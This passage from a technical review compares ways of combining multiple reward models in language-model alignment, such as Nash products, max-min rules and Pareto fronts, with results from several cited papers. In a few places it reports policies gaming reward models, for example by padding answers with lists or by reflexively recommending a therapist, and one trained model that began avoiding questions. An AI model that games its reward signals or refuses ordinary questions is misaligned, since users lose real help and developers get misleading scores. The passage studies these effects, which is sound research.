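In *GTALIGN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a product of this kind. They give each response a score $U$ for the user's benefit and a score $L$ for what they call the model's welfare, and use $\sqrt{UL}$ as the reward. Half of $U$ is the quality of the answer, and the rest depends on its length and how long the user has to wait. $L$ also includes quality and length, but 40% of it depends on whether the model laid out its reasoning correctly. They chose the product because it is zero whenever either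 score is zero and because it encourages the model to improve whichever score is lower.

They compared it with adding the two scores at equal weight:

| Test | Answer quality, sum | Answer quality, product | $U$, sum | $U$, product | $L$, sum | $L$, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.419 | 0.498 | 0.292 | 0.417 | 0.626 | 0.611 |
| Writing | 0.725 | 0.762 | 0.397 | 0.465 | 0.780 | 0.753 |
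| Ambiguous questions | 0.910 | 0.923 | 0.618 | 0.656 | 0.798 | 0.816 |
| Safety | 0.609 | 0.980 | 0.620 | 0.622 | 0.804 | 0.824 |

Zhu and colleagues emphasise that the product gave the highest "social welfare" on all four tests, but they define social welfare as $\sqrt{UL}$, the quantity they trained on. The answer-quality scores are better evidence, and they rose on every test. The huge gap on safety probably overstates the difference in the models' behaviour, since a separate check on the same kind of prompts found 97.3% of responses appropriate with the product and 94.3% with the sum.

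Before it answers, the model has to estimate payoffs for itself and the user. The paper describes the next step as maximising the geometric mean of these payoffs, but the training prompt's instruction is to pick the strategy with the largest sum. The prompt also allows negative payoffs, for which a geometric mean wouldn't make sense. Both scores run from 0 to 1 by design, so the experiment doesn't test whether a product works with arbitrary scales.

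### Bargaining over each update

Nash-MTL, a method from 2022, applies the product to individual training steps. Each objective has a gradient, the direction of change to the model that improves that objective fastest. The method looks for a small update that maximises the product of the objectives' predicted improvements. Its fallback is to make no update, which addresses the zero-point problem because leaving the model unchanged gives zero improvement on any scale.

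Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, tested Nash-MTL and eight other ways of combining objectives for interference, where some objectives improve while another gets worse. On maths problems, the objectives were accuracy, clarity and conciseness. With two Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy fell by at least 0.10 from its peak under Nash-MTL and every other established method except one, which changed the models very little or failed to learn. With Qwen3-1.7B, only the plain sum caused interference, so Nash-MTL did better there.

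On a test of following instructions, the results for one of the Qwen2.5 models were as follows, with standard deviations over three runs:

| Method | Helpfulness | Following constraints | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.715 ± 0.032 | 0.693 ± 0.039 | 0.904 ± 0.027 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.628 ± 0.307 | 0.674 ± 0.072 | 0.961 ± 0.024 |

Nash-MTL's helpfulness varied so much between runs that its lower average means little, but developers are unlikely to want a method this inconsistent. Helpfulness was measured only by word count, capped at 150, so it conflicted directly with conciseness. Lu and Jiang's results suggest that bargaining over gradients doesn't eliminate interference. But all their rewards were between 0 and 1, so the results don't show how much bargaining would help with two learned reward models on very different scales.

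### Bargaining between moral theories

Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt carry Nash's rule over to moral uncertainty in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They treat moral theories as delegates who negotiate about what to do, with more bargaining power for the more probable theories. Someone with credence $p_i$ in theory $i$ then maximises

$$\prod_i \big(v_i(A) - d_i\big)^{p_i}$$

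Multiplying is attractive because it doesn't require deciding how a unit of value on one theory compares with a unit on another. A theory also can't dominate by having astronomical stakes, because multiplying all its values by a trillion doesn't change how the options rank.

In a single decision, however, this insensitivity to stakes looks like a defect. Suppose you give 60% credence to a theory that ranks A above B and 40% to a theory that ranks B above A, and let the fallback be the worst option on each theory. If you choose A with probability $q$, the gains are proportional to $q$ and $1-q$, so their weighted product is proportional to $q^{0.6}(1-q)^{0.4}$, which is largest at $q = 0.6$. The rule therefore requires choosing A with 60% probability, even if the choice is trivial on the first theory and A is a catastrophe on the second.

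Bargaining over several decisions together works much better than bargaining over each one separately. Suppose two theories have equal credence and disagree about two decisions. The first decision is worth 9 points to theory 1 and 1 point to theory 2, and the second is worth 1 point to theory 1 and 9 points to theory 2. Separate bargaining settles each decision with a fair coin toss, so each theory's expected total is 5 points. Joint bargaining gives the first decision to theory 1 and the second to theory 2, so each theory gets 9 points.

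The advice therefore depends on how many decisions we put into the bargain, a problem Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss themselves. Bargaining over each decision separately also leads into Gustafsson's trap. In the pair of decisions he uses against normalization, it gives an average of 3.64 on both theories, while going down both times gives 4. Bargaining over complete plans avoids this, but Gustafsson's objection to normalizing over complete plans applies here too.

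The other difficulty is that a person weighing several theories has no obvious fallback, the way a negotiator can walk away without a deal. One option is to pick a theory at random, with probabilities equal to the credences, and follow it. In the 60–40 case, that already means choosing A 60% of the time, and any change that is better by one theory is worse by the other, so there is nothing left to bargain about. Choosing a fallback is easier when training a model, because a developer who dislikes every candidate can keep the reference policy.

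### Good on every property

Wang and colleagues arrive at a different product by asking for the probability that a response is good in every respect. They call a response good on a property if a labeller would prefer it, on that property, to a chosen reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of this is $\sigma(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x))$, where $r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the reference response's reward. If the judgements on different properties are independent, the chance that the response is good on all of them is the product of these chances. The logarithm of that product is the new reward:

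$$u(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

The logarithm comes from the exact solution of the training problem, in which the ideal policy multiplies the reference policy's probabilities by $\exp(u/\beta)$. With $\beta = 1$ and this choice of $u$, that factor is the probability that a response is good on every property. The trained policy then produces responses as if we sampled from the reference policy and kept only those that labellers judged good on every property.

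The two responses from earlier have equal sums of raw rewards, but one has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each property, while the other has chances of 45% and 99%. The products of these chances are 0.81 and 0.45, so training on the new reward makes the first response about 1.8 times as likely relative to the second.

Independence here means that, for a given prompt and response, knowing the verdict on helpfulness doesn't help predict the verdict on harmlessness. This could easily fail, for instance if some labellers dislike evasive answers and mark them down on everything. It hardly matters in this example, because whatever the dependence, the chance of being good on both lies between 80% and 90% for the first response and between 44% and 45% for the second. But if both chances were 50%, the true figure could be anything from 0% to 50%, while the formula gives 25%.

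Unlike Nash's product, this one also works for responses that are worse than the reference. The weight on each reward is the slope of $\log \sigma$, which equals the chance of losing to the reference. This weight is close to 1 far below the reference, where the rule behaves like a plain sum, and falls close to 0 far above it, where further improvement adds almost nothing to the combined score.

A refusal can therefore serve as the reference for harmlessness, and Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" when they trained on harmlessness alone. For helpfulness alone, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of reward among the reference policy's responses to each prompt. When combining the two, they lowered the references, starting from the median, because it is harder to do well on both. The references also act as weights. If a developer lowers the reference for one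 reward, more responses score well above it, and training shifts toward improving the other reward.

### The helpful and harmless experiment

Wang and colleagues tested this in 2024 on a very small version of Google's PaLM 2. They trained one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness on human comparisons published by Anthropic. They compared their method with a weighted sum of the raw rewards, trying nine weights and keeping the best. A larger reward model not used in training then judged the responses. A response counted as a win only if it beat the untrained model's median response on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

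Policies trained with the log-sigmoid rewards won more often than those trained with the raw sum, however far training had moved them. The gap was widest among the policies that had moved furthest, where further training on the raw sum made the policy worse. The log-sigmoid rewards also led to more balanced results, with fewer responses that did very well on one property and badly on the other.

The transformation also helped when the policy was trained on helpfulness or harmlessness alone, so some of its benefit doesn't come from combining rewards. It helped because it stops rewarding the policy for raising a score that is already high. With raw rewards, the policy learned to raise its helpfulness score by writing lists and its harmlessness score by recommending a therapist or lawyer. The transformation reduced both behaviors.

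Wang and colleagues argue reasonably that how the rewards are combined matters too. They drew up to 191 responses from the untrained model and kept the one with the highest combined reward. This leaves little room for exploiting the reward model, and the transformed rewards still did better. But they counted only responses that were good on both properties, which favours a method designed to produce such responses. Someone who would accept a slightly less harmless answer for a much more helpful one might prefer the weighted sum.

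### Stronger penalties for low scores

*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) followed up with a transformation based on economists' models of consumption. A slice of bread is worth far more to someone who is starving than to someone with a full pantry. Economists express this with the Inada conditions, under which one more unit always adds value, but adds less the more someone already has. The added value approaches zero as supplies grow without limit, and it grows without limit as supplies run out.

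The version that worked best in their tests uses a threshold $\tau$ and a penalty factor $k$:

$$u(r) = \begin{cases} \log(r - \tau + 1) & \text{if } r > \tau \\ k\,(r - \tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau \end{cases}$$

With $k = 2$, each point below the threshold counts double, and each point above it counts for less than the one before. This only loosely follows the Inada conditions, since the slope below the threshold stays at 2 instead of growing without limit.

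The weights that the three rules give to a reward, depending on its lead over the fallback, the reference response or the threshold, are quite different:

| Lead | Nash product | Log-sigmoid | Threshold rule, $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | not allowed | 0.88 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.17 |

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, another small Google model, on the same Anthropic data. They transformed only the harmlessness reward and added the raw helpfulness reward to it. They used a larger Gemma model to compare the trained model's responses with those of a model trained on a plain sum of the two rewards. Excluding ties, the model trained with the transformed reward won 75% of comparisons for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness, so it became safer with no apparent loss of helpfulness.

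Most of the benefit seems to come from the penalty. Replacing the logarithm with a straight line made little difference. Removing the extra penalty made the model slightly less harmless and, oddly, much less helpful, because it began to avoid answering questions.

They set the threshold to zero for every prompt, which is puzzling because each prompt has its own arbitrary zero point. Wang and colleagues found that the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of zero did worse than the raw reward. Perhaps the Gemma reward models happened to have similar zero points across prompts, or perhaps the threshold rule is less sensitive to the choice of reference because it flattens out more slowly. Either way, a developer with different reward models would have to search for a new threshold.

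### Why the log-sigmoid still depends on scale

Subtracting the reference response's reward removes the arbitrary constant for each prompt, since both rewards include it. The subtraction does not remove the factor that reflects the labellers' consistency. Doubling the rewards doubles the difference $t$ between them, and $\sigma(2t)$ is not a fixed multiple of $\sigma(t)$.

This can reverse a choice. Suppose response A has an 88% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 38% chance on harmlessness, while response B has chances of 50% and 62%. The products are 0.33 and 0.31, so A is slightly ahead. Now suppose labellers who are twice as consistent judge harmlessness. The chances on harmlessness become 27% for A and 73% for B. The products become 0.24 and 0.37, so B wins clearly, although neither response has changed.

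Each factor predicts how often a response will beat the reference, so a developer can check the scale of the reward, which has no such definite meaning in a plain sum. A response that leads the reference by one point should win 73% of new comparisons. If it wins only 60%, the reward model exaggerates the gaps between responses, and the developer can shrink them before combining the rewards. This corrects for overconfident training, but not for differences between labellers. Even if the reward models predicted both pools of labellers perfectly, A and B would still swap ranks when the careful labellers took over the labelling.

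## Protecting the reward with the lowest score

A max-min rule picks the policy whose lowest score is highest. It gives all the weight to the reward with the lowest score, whereas the Nash product gives the most weight, but not all, to the reward that has gained least. Zhong and colleagues place both rules in one family. They raise each group's average reward to a power $\alpha$, take the mean over groups, and raise the result to the power $1/\alpha$. This gives the ordinary average when $\alpha$ is 1, the Nash product as $\alpha$ approaches 0, and the lowest reward as $\alpha$ approaches $-\infty$.

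### The case against averaging

In a sum, a large enough gain on one reward makes up for any loss on another. A model can offset dangerous answers with very helpful ones, and a large group's preferences can override a small group's whenever they conflict. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) starts instead from the egalitarian principle that society should make its worst-off member as well off as possible.

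Chakraborty and colleagues trace the problem to the reward model. When a developer fits a single reward model to everyone's choices, it learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the labels. If 90% of the labels come from people who always prefer one answer and 10% from people who always prefer another, the model learns that the first answer wins 90% of the time, and training favours that answer for everybody. They prove a lower bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best policy for a given group. The bound rises as the group's preferences become more unusual and as its share of the population shrinks.

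Their alternative is to learn a reward $r_u$ for each group $u$ and solve

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Developers often don't know which annotators belong together, so the algorithm also has to find the groups.

1. Assign each annotator to whichever reward model makes that person's recorded choices most probable.
2. Retrain each reward model on the choices of its own annotators, and repeat both steps until the models settle.
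3. Calculate the policy's average reward under each model and find the lowest.
4. Update the policy to raise that reward, with the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy, and go back to step 3.

The last two steps alternate between rewards whenever a different one becomes the lowest. Over many updates this resembles training on a weighted sum, and the mathematics confirms the resemblance. If $V_i(\pi)$ is the average of reward $i$, then

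$$\max_\pi \min_i V_i(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} \;=\; \min_{\lambda} \max_\pi \sum_i \lambda_i V_i(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

where the weights $\lambda_i$ are at least zero and add up to one. The max-min policy is therefore also the best policy for some weighted sum. The developer doesn't choose the exchange rate, but there still is one, and it depends on which rewards have low scores.

### Two tests of max-min training

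Chakraborty and colleagues first trained GPT-2, a small and now very old language model, to write film reviews. In the training data, 80% of the simulated annotators preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. With a single reward model, the reviews became positive but stayed long. Max-min training made them positive and short. This is an easy case because a review can be both short and positive.

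The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 played the annotators. When the two groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy. When the first group was ten times as large, this fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. The clustering step put every annotator in the right group after four rounds. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers to 50 prompts with those of the original Tulu model. These are the win rates for one of the three pairs of groups:

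| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Single reward, groups equal in size | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, first group ten times as large | 55.1% | 45.1% |

The last row makes max-min look better than it should, because the max-min model seems to have learned from groups of equal size. The second row is the fairer comparison. Max-min beat that baseline for both groups in all three pairs, by 0.8 to 8 points, but with only 50 prompts most of these differences could easily be chance.

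Group size matters because each group's reward model learns only from that group's labels. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) point out that the worst-off group may also have the least data. The bound on a reward model's error is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so the bound for a group that supplies 1% of the labels is about ten times as large as it would be if the group supplied all of them. Max-min training may then maximize the score from the least accurate reward model.

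To remedy this, they give the groups' reward models a shared layer, which learns from everyone's choices, and a small separate output for each group. They tested this on film reviews and school maths. For film reviews, the minority wanted positive, fairly short ones, while the majority cared only that they were short. For maths, the minority wanted detailed explanations and the majority wanted brief answers. The table gives the minority's average score.

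| Minority's share | Reviews, max-min | Reviews, shared layer | Maths, max-min | Maths, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Max-min training on the true scores instead of learned rewards reached 0.808 on reviews and about 0.41 on maths. The shared layer closed part of the gap to these results when the minority was small. On maths, separate reward models did better once the minority supplied 15% of the data, presumably because they no longer needed the majority's labels. But they did worse with 5% than with 1%, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation.

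Max-min also ignores every reward except the lowest at each step. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) warn in *APPA* that learning may stall once the worst group has improved. They trained models to predict how different countries and demographic groups answer survey questions, and gave every group some weight, with more for groups that had scored badly so far. A group averaging 0.6 gets more than seven times the weight of one averaging 0.8. This weighting improved the worst group's score by up to 28% over plain averaging, and in most tests it gave a higher overall average than max-min. Comparing reward levels is fairly reasonable here because the same formula measures how closely the model matches each group's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Separately trained reward models have no such shared formula or scale.

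### What leximin adds

Suppose no available policy can raise harmlessness above 2, and two policies that reach 2 score 3 and 9 on helpfulness. Max-min ranks them equally because the lowest score of each is 2.

Leximin breaks such ties. It sorts each policy's scores from lowest to highest and compares the lowest ones first. If they are equal, it compares the second-lowest, and so on. Here it picks the policy with a helpfulness of 9. More generally, when leximin picks a policy, no other available policy scores higher on one reward without scoring lower on another.

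But it lets any gain in the lowest score outweigh any loss in the higher ones, so scores of 2.01 and 3 beat scores of 2 and 9. Developers estimate average rewards from samples, so they will hardly ever see an exact tie. They would have to decide how small a difference counts as a tie and express that tolerance in points whose size is arbitrary.

### Why both shift and scale matter

Max-min depends on which score is lowest, so it requires level comparability, which preference labels don't provide. Because it compares averages, its choice is guaranteed to stay the same only if all the rewards are shifted by the same amount and rescaled by the same factor.

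Adding a constant $b$ to one reward can remove that reward from the decision altogether. Take two rewards with averages $V_1$ and $V_2$. If

$$b > \max_\pi V_1(\pi) - \min_\pi V_2(\pi),$$

then $V_2(\pi) + b$ is larger than $V_1(\pi)$ for every policy. The lower of the two is always $V_1$, and training ignores the second reward. In the wasps' nest example, adding 100 to every harmlessness score makes no difference to a weighted sum, but it makes max-min choose the answer with the dangerous method.

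Scale works the other way round from a sum. Suppose all the averages are positive and we multiply $V_2$ by a positive number $a$. If

$$a < \frac{\min_\pi V_1(\pi)}{\max_\pi V_2(\pi)},$$

then $a V_2$ is always the lower score, and the second reward decides everything. In a sum, making $a$ this small would leave the second reward with little or no influence.

Less extreme changes also matter. Suppose a developer can blend a frank policy, which scores 8 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, with a guarded one, which scores 2 and 6. If the blend uses the frank policy a fraction $q$ of the time, helpfulness averages $2 + 6q$ and harmlessness $6 - 4q$. If we ignore the penalty for leaving the reference policy, these are the best blends:

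| Change to the harmlessness scores | Frank share, max-min | Frank share, sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 100% |
| Add 3 | 70% | 100% |
| Add 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Halve | 12.5% | 100% |
| Double | 71% | 0% |

Doubling the harmlessness scores means that maximising the sum always selects the guarded policy, while max-min moves towards the frank one. So if the zero points stay fixed and the scores are positive, more careful harmlessness labellers would make a max-min model less harmless by increasing the scale of the scores. If the scores are negative, the effect on max-min reverses, because doubling a negative number lowers it.

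Uniform "reward inflation" matters when protecting the lowest score, although it doesn't affect how a weighted sum ranks responses. The published MaxMin-RLHF algorithm doesn't correct for it and compares the groups' raw averages. Zhong and colleagues avoid part of the problem by adding the same constant to every group's reward. The size of this constant doesn't affect the choice under max-min, though it does with the Nash product. However, the rewards would fit the labels just as well if each group had a different constant.

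The theory of SharedRep-RLHF has the same problem. Mukherjee and colleagues state that the group with the lowest reward is always the one whose ideal policy is most spread out over different responses. But adding a constant to a group's reward can change which group has the lowest reward without changing any group's ideal policy. The statement can therefore hold only if something else has already fixed the rewards' zero points, and their estimate of how much data the method needs relies on this statement.

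### Measuring gains from the reference policy

The simplest fix is to subtract from each reward its average under the reference policy, then raise the smallest of the resulting gains. The subtraction removes the arbitrary constants, as it does in the Nash product.

Comparing gains also changes whom the rule protects. The rule now prioritizes a group that was well served at the start and has gained 1 point over a group that was badly served and has gained 2. Someone who chose max-min to help the worst-off might not accept this.

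The units still have to be comparable. *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations: Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Kalai, 1977) studied bargaining rules that keep the two sides' gains in a fixed proportion. If a developer doubles one reward, its gains double, and the rule gives that reward less weight.

Dividing the gains by the reference policy's standard deviation would also remove the scale. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes a way to do this, although it uses the results in a weighted total. Before reinforcement learning, the developer samples many responses from the starting policy, measures each reward's mean and standard deviation, and keeps these numbers fixed during training. A standard deviation taken over all prompts includes the arbitrary differences between prompts, so for max-min, measuring the spread among responses to the same prompt would be safer.

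### Equal fractions of the best possible gain

The bargaining rule in Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, removes both the shift and the scale. It keeps Nash's first three conditions and replaces the fourth, about removing unchosen deals. Under the new condition, if one side's best available outcome improves for every level the other side might demand, the first side shouldn't end up worse off.

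For two sides, only one rule meets all four conditions. It gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could have gained, and makes that fraction as large as possible. *The Kalai-Smorodinski solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization* (2019) uses an extension to any number of objectives, which raises the smallest fraction:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_i \; \frac{V_i(\pi) - d_i}{M_i - d_i}$$

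Here $d_i$ is the fallback score and $M_i$ is the highest achievable average for reward $i$. If we replace $r_i$ with $a_i r_i + b_i$, $b_i$ cancels in each difference and $a_i$ cancels in the fraction. *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization* (2021) describes the rule as attractive for problems with many objectives because it returns a single solution without first mapping out all the possible compromises.

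To find $M_i$, a developer has to train an extra policy for each reward. These policies should all be allowed to move the same distance from the reference policy. Using the same $\beta$ for all of them would let the rewards' arbitrary scales affect the result again, because a reward with larger numbers would move its policy further from the reference and make the best possible gain look larger.

The largest gain on a reward can also come from a policy nobody wants. Suppose the reference policy scores 2 on both rewards in the example above. The frank policy then gains 6 points of helpfulness, the guarded one gains 4 points of harmlessness, and equal fractions of these maximum gains require an even blend. Suppose another policy could exploit the helpfulness reward model and gain 24 points while greatly reducing harmlessness. The frank policy's 6 points would then be only a quarter of the maximum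 gain, so the rule would raise its share of the blend from 50% to 80%. Developers can prevent this by counting only policies that leave no reward below the reference. But an exploit that lowers no measured reward, such as padding answers with lists, would still distort the range.

### The largest regret

A developer could lower the largest regret instead of raising the smallest gain. The regret for a reward is the best average score that any available policy can achieve on it, minus the chosen policy's average score. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that a limit on regret for one set of options doesn't generally hold for another, so the developer would have to recalculate the limit whenever the available policies change.

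Regret seems closer to the original complaint about neglected minorities. *MaxMin-RLHF* gives a lower bound on how far a policy falls short of the best one for a group, which is the group's regret if we ignore the penalty for leaving the reference policy. But the method raises the lowest reward, which can belong to a different group from the one with the most regret.

Like a gain, a regret doesn't change when someone adds a constant to the reward. But scale has the opposite effect, since larger numbers produce larger regrets and so attract more attention. Dividing each regret by the best possible gain fixes this and leads back to Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, because

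$$\frac{M_i - V_i(\pi)}{M_i - d_i} = 1 - \frac{V_i(\pi) - d_i}{M_i - d_i}$$

The table shows how much each rule uses the frank policy in the same example.

| Rule | Original scores | Harmlessness plus 10 | Harmlessness doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest minimum score | 40% | 100% | 71% |
| Highest minimum gain | 40% | 40% | 57% |
| Lowest maximum regret | 60% | 60% | 43% |
| Equal fractions | 50% | 50% | 50% |

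*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) compared the first and third of these approaches in a different setting, where a program recommends something to a person whose preferences it knows only roughly. On artificial data, each approach did better by its own measure, and the regret approach took more computing. A developer has to choose between them based on what they want to protect.

### Win rates

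Another way to avoid depending on the rewards' scales is to use win rates. For each reward, the developer measures how often the trained policy's response scores higher than the reference policy's response to the same prompt, then trains the policy to raise the lowest of these win rates. Changing a reward's scale doesn't affect its win rate as long as the responses stay in the same order. If there are no ties, a win rate of 50% means no improvement over the reference policy, whichever reward is used.

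The drawback is that the size of a win no longer matters. Avoiding a slightly rude phrase counts as much as avoiding instructions for a poison. Using the Bradley-Terry probability of each win would restore some information about size, but the result would again depend on how consistent the labellers were. Zhong and colleagues also have a method that uses the groups' choice probabilities directly and needs no rewards, but it averages the groups' preferences, so it gives the worst-off group no special protection.

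### Sudden changes and faulty reward models

A tiny change of scale can completely change what leximin protects. Suppose a developer has to choose between two finished models:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Second | 9.00 | 2.02 |

Leximin picks the second model, whose lowest score is 2.02. If all the harmlessness scores shrink by 2%, the second model's lowest score becomes 1.98 and leximin picks the first. A change that nobody would notice has made the developer give up seven points of helpfulness for about one point of harmlessness. A plain sum favours the second model by a wide margin both before and after the change.

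Max-min makes the same jump here. The jump is less of a problem during training with two rewards, because the updates alternate between them and the policy can settle on a blend that shifts gradually as the scale changes. Normalising the scores doesn't prevent jumps when choosing between finished models, because developers can only estimate the best possible gains, and a small error in the estimate has the same effect as a small change of scale.

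If a faulty reward model gives every response a very low score, raw max-min optimizes that model's reward at every step and ignores the others. In a weighted sum, the same fault would be harmless because the low scores would only add a constant. I think this is reason enough not to use max-min on raw rewards from separately trained models.

Defenders of max-min can reply that equal fractions limit the damage. Suppose there are $n$ rewards, and we count only policies that leave none of them below the reference. A developer could choose at random, with equal chances, among the $n$ policies that are each best for one reward. Each reward would then get its best possible gain $1/n$ of the time and never fall below the reference, so it would average at least $1/n$ of that gain. The rule makes the smallest fraction as large as possible, so it also guarantees every reward at least $1/n$. If one of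 three rewards is faulty, the other two still get at least a third of their best possible gains.

Adding a copy of a style reward never changes which score is lowest, whereas a sum of standardised rewards would count style twice. However, protecting the lowest score gives a faulty reward model that measures something different as much protection as an accurate one, and with ten rewards the guarantee falls to a tenth of the best possible gain.

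## Leaving the trade-off open with a Pareto front

Each rule so far produces a single policy, so it settles the trade-off before anyone sees how the trained model behaves. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) object that this leaves the decision to engineers and makes it less transparent. They propose training a set of policies with different trade-offs and choosing between them afterwards.

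One policy dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, so moving along it always means giving up some of one reward to gain some of another. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that these are the policies to keep because, if all we know about a user is that they prefer higher rewards to lower ones, any policy on the front could be their favourite.

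### Why rescaling doesn't change the front

As before, $V_i(\pi)$ is the average of reward $i$ under policy $\pi$. If we replace each reward $r_i$ with $a_i r_i + b_i$, where $a_i$ is positive, then for any two policies

$$a_i V_i(\pi) + b_i \ge a_i V_i(\pi') + b_i \quad\text{exactly when}\quad V_i(\pi) \ge V_i(\pi').$$

The same holds for strict inequalities, so every policy dominates the same policies as before, and the front contains the same policies. The constant $b_i$ can differ from prompt to prompt, as it does in preference data, because every policy answers the same prompts.

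The factor $a_i$ has to be the same for every prompt. If labellers judge harmlessness more consistently on medical prompts than on cooking prompts, the medical prompts count for more in the average, and the front can change.

Transformations that bend the scale can also change the front, because a policy can mix responses. Suppose there are three possible responses to a prompt, with these scores for helpfulness and harmlessness:

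| Response | Original scores | Square roots of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| B | 4 and 4 | 2 and 2 |
| C | 0 and 9 | 0 and 3 |

With the original scores, a policy that tosses a coin between A and C averages 4.5 on both rewards, so it dominates the policy that always gives B. After we take square roots, the coin toss averages only 1.5 on both, and the policy that always gives B is on the front, even though the order of the responses on each reward hasn't changed. A log-sigmoid transformation can change the front in the same way.

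### The ideal policies keep their places too

The penalty for leaving the reference policy doesn't spoil this result. Dividing each reward's weight by $\beta$ gives a number $w_i$, and the ideal policy for a weighted sum is

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_w(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\Big(\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big).$$

If we replace $r_i$ with $a_i r_i + b_i$, where $a_i > 0$, $Z_w(x)$ cancels the constants $b_i$, and the weights $w_i$ now give the policy that the weights $a_i w_i$ gave before. As the $w_i$ range over all positive numbers, so do the $a_i w_i$, so rescaling a reward changes which weights give each policy but not the set of policies.

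In practice, developers usually fix $\beta$ and make the weights add up to one. Doubling the harmlessness reward then does change the family, because the policy trained with all the weight on harmlessness moves further from the reference policy. Developers have to vary $\beta$ as well to get the original family back.

### Four ways to produce a family

The most direct method is to train a separate model for each of several reward weightings. This takes a lot of compute, and a developer may need many models because, as Rame and colleagues note, small changes in preference can lead to very different solutions.

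Their own method trains one specialist for each reward, all from the same starting model, and then averages the specialists' parameters. If a user wants to weight two rewards 30% and 70%, each parameter in the combined network is 30% of the first specialist's value plus 70% of the second's. This works surprisingly well, probably because the specialists stay close to their common starting point. When they tested it with LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, on summarising posts and news articles, averages of two specialists traced nearly the same front as many separately trained models.

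A developer can also mix the specialists while they write. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, set out the formula behind this. If $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the ideal policies for two rewards and the weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ add up to one, then

$$\pi_1^{\alpha_1}\,\pi_2^{\alpha_2} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha_1 r_1 + \alpha_2 r_2}{\beta}\right),$$

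which is the ideal policy for the weighted sum. The formula is exact for whole responses, but in practice the specialists' probabilities have to be combined one word at a time, which is only an approximation, and every specialist has to run for every word. *MATO* (2026) also adjusts the weights as the response unfolds. In its tests, simply stating the preferences in the prompt gave good responses but poorly spread fronts.

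The fourth approach trains a single model with the weights as an input. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, write the weights into the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." During training, their method concentrates on the weights for which the model currently performs worst. With LLaMA-2-7B and two rewards, training took 102 GPU hours for a separate model at each of eleven weights, 18.5 for two specialists for averaging, and 9 for the single model. The single model's front was also at least as good as those of the other methods.

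Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, get a single model to respond to the weights in another way. Their method, LambdaMix, leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter, for each reward. The user's weights set how strongly each adapter acts. During training, the same weights also combine the standardised rewards. They trained several Qwen and Olmo models for helpfulness and harmlessness and measured how far each average score moved as the weights changed. These are the results for the Qwen model with 9 billion parameters:

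| Method | Training runs | Range of helpfulness | Range of harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Weights in the prompt | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Averaging two specialists | 2 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Five separate models | 5 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

At equal weights, LambdaMix also scored higher on both rewards than any of the separately trained models. When Karouzos and Aletras varied only the adapters or only the reward weights during training, the range of helpfulness fell below 0.14, so the adapters alone don't explain the wide range.

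Putting the weights in the prompt had little effect here, although Lee and colleagues got responses ranging from a full answer to a refusal that way. The two teams used different models and training methods, so it's hard to say which difference mattered.

### What 50/50 means on a slider

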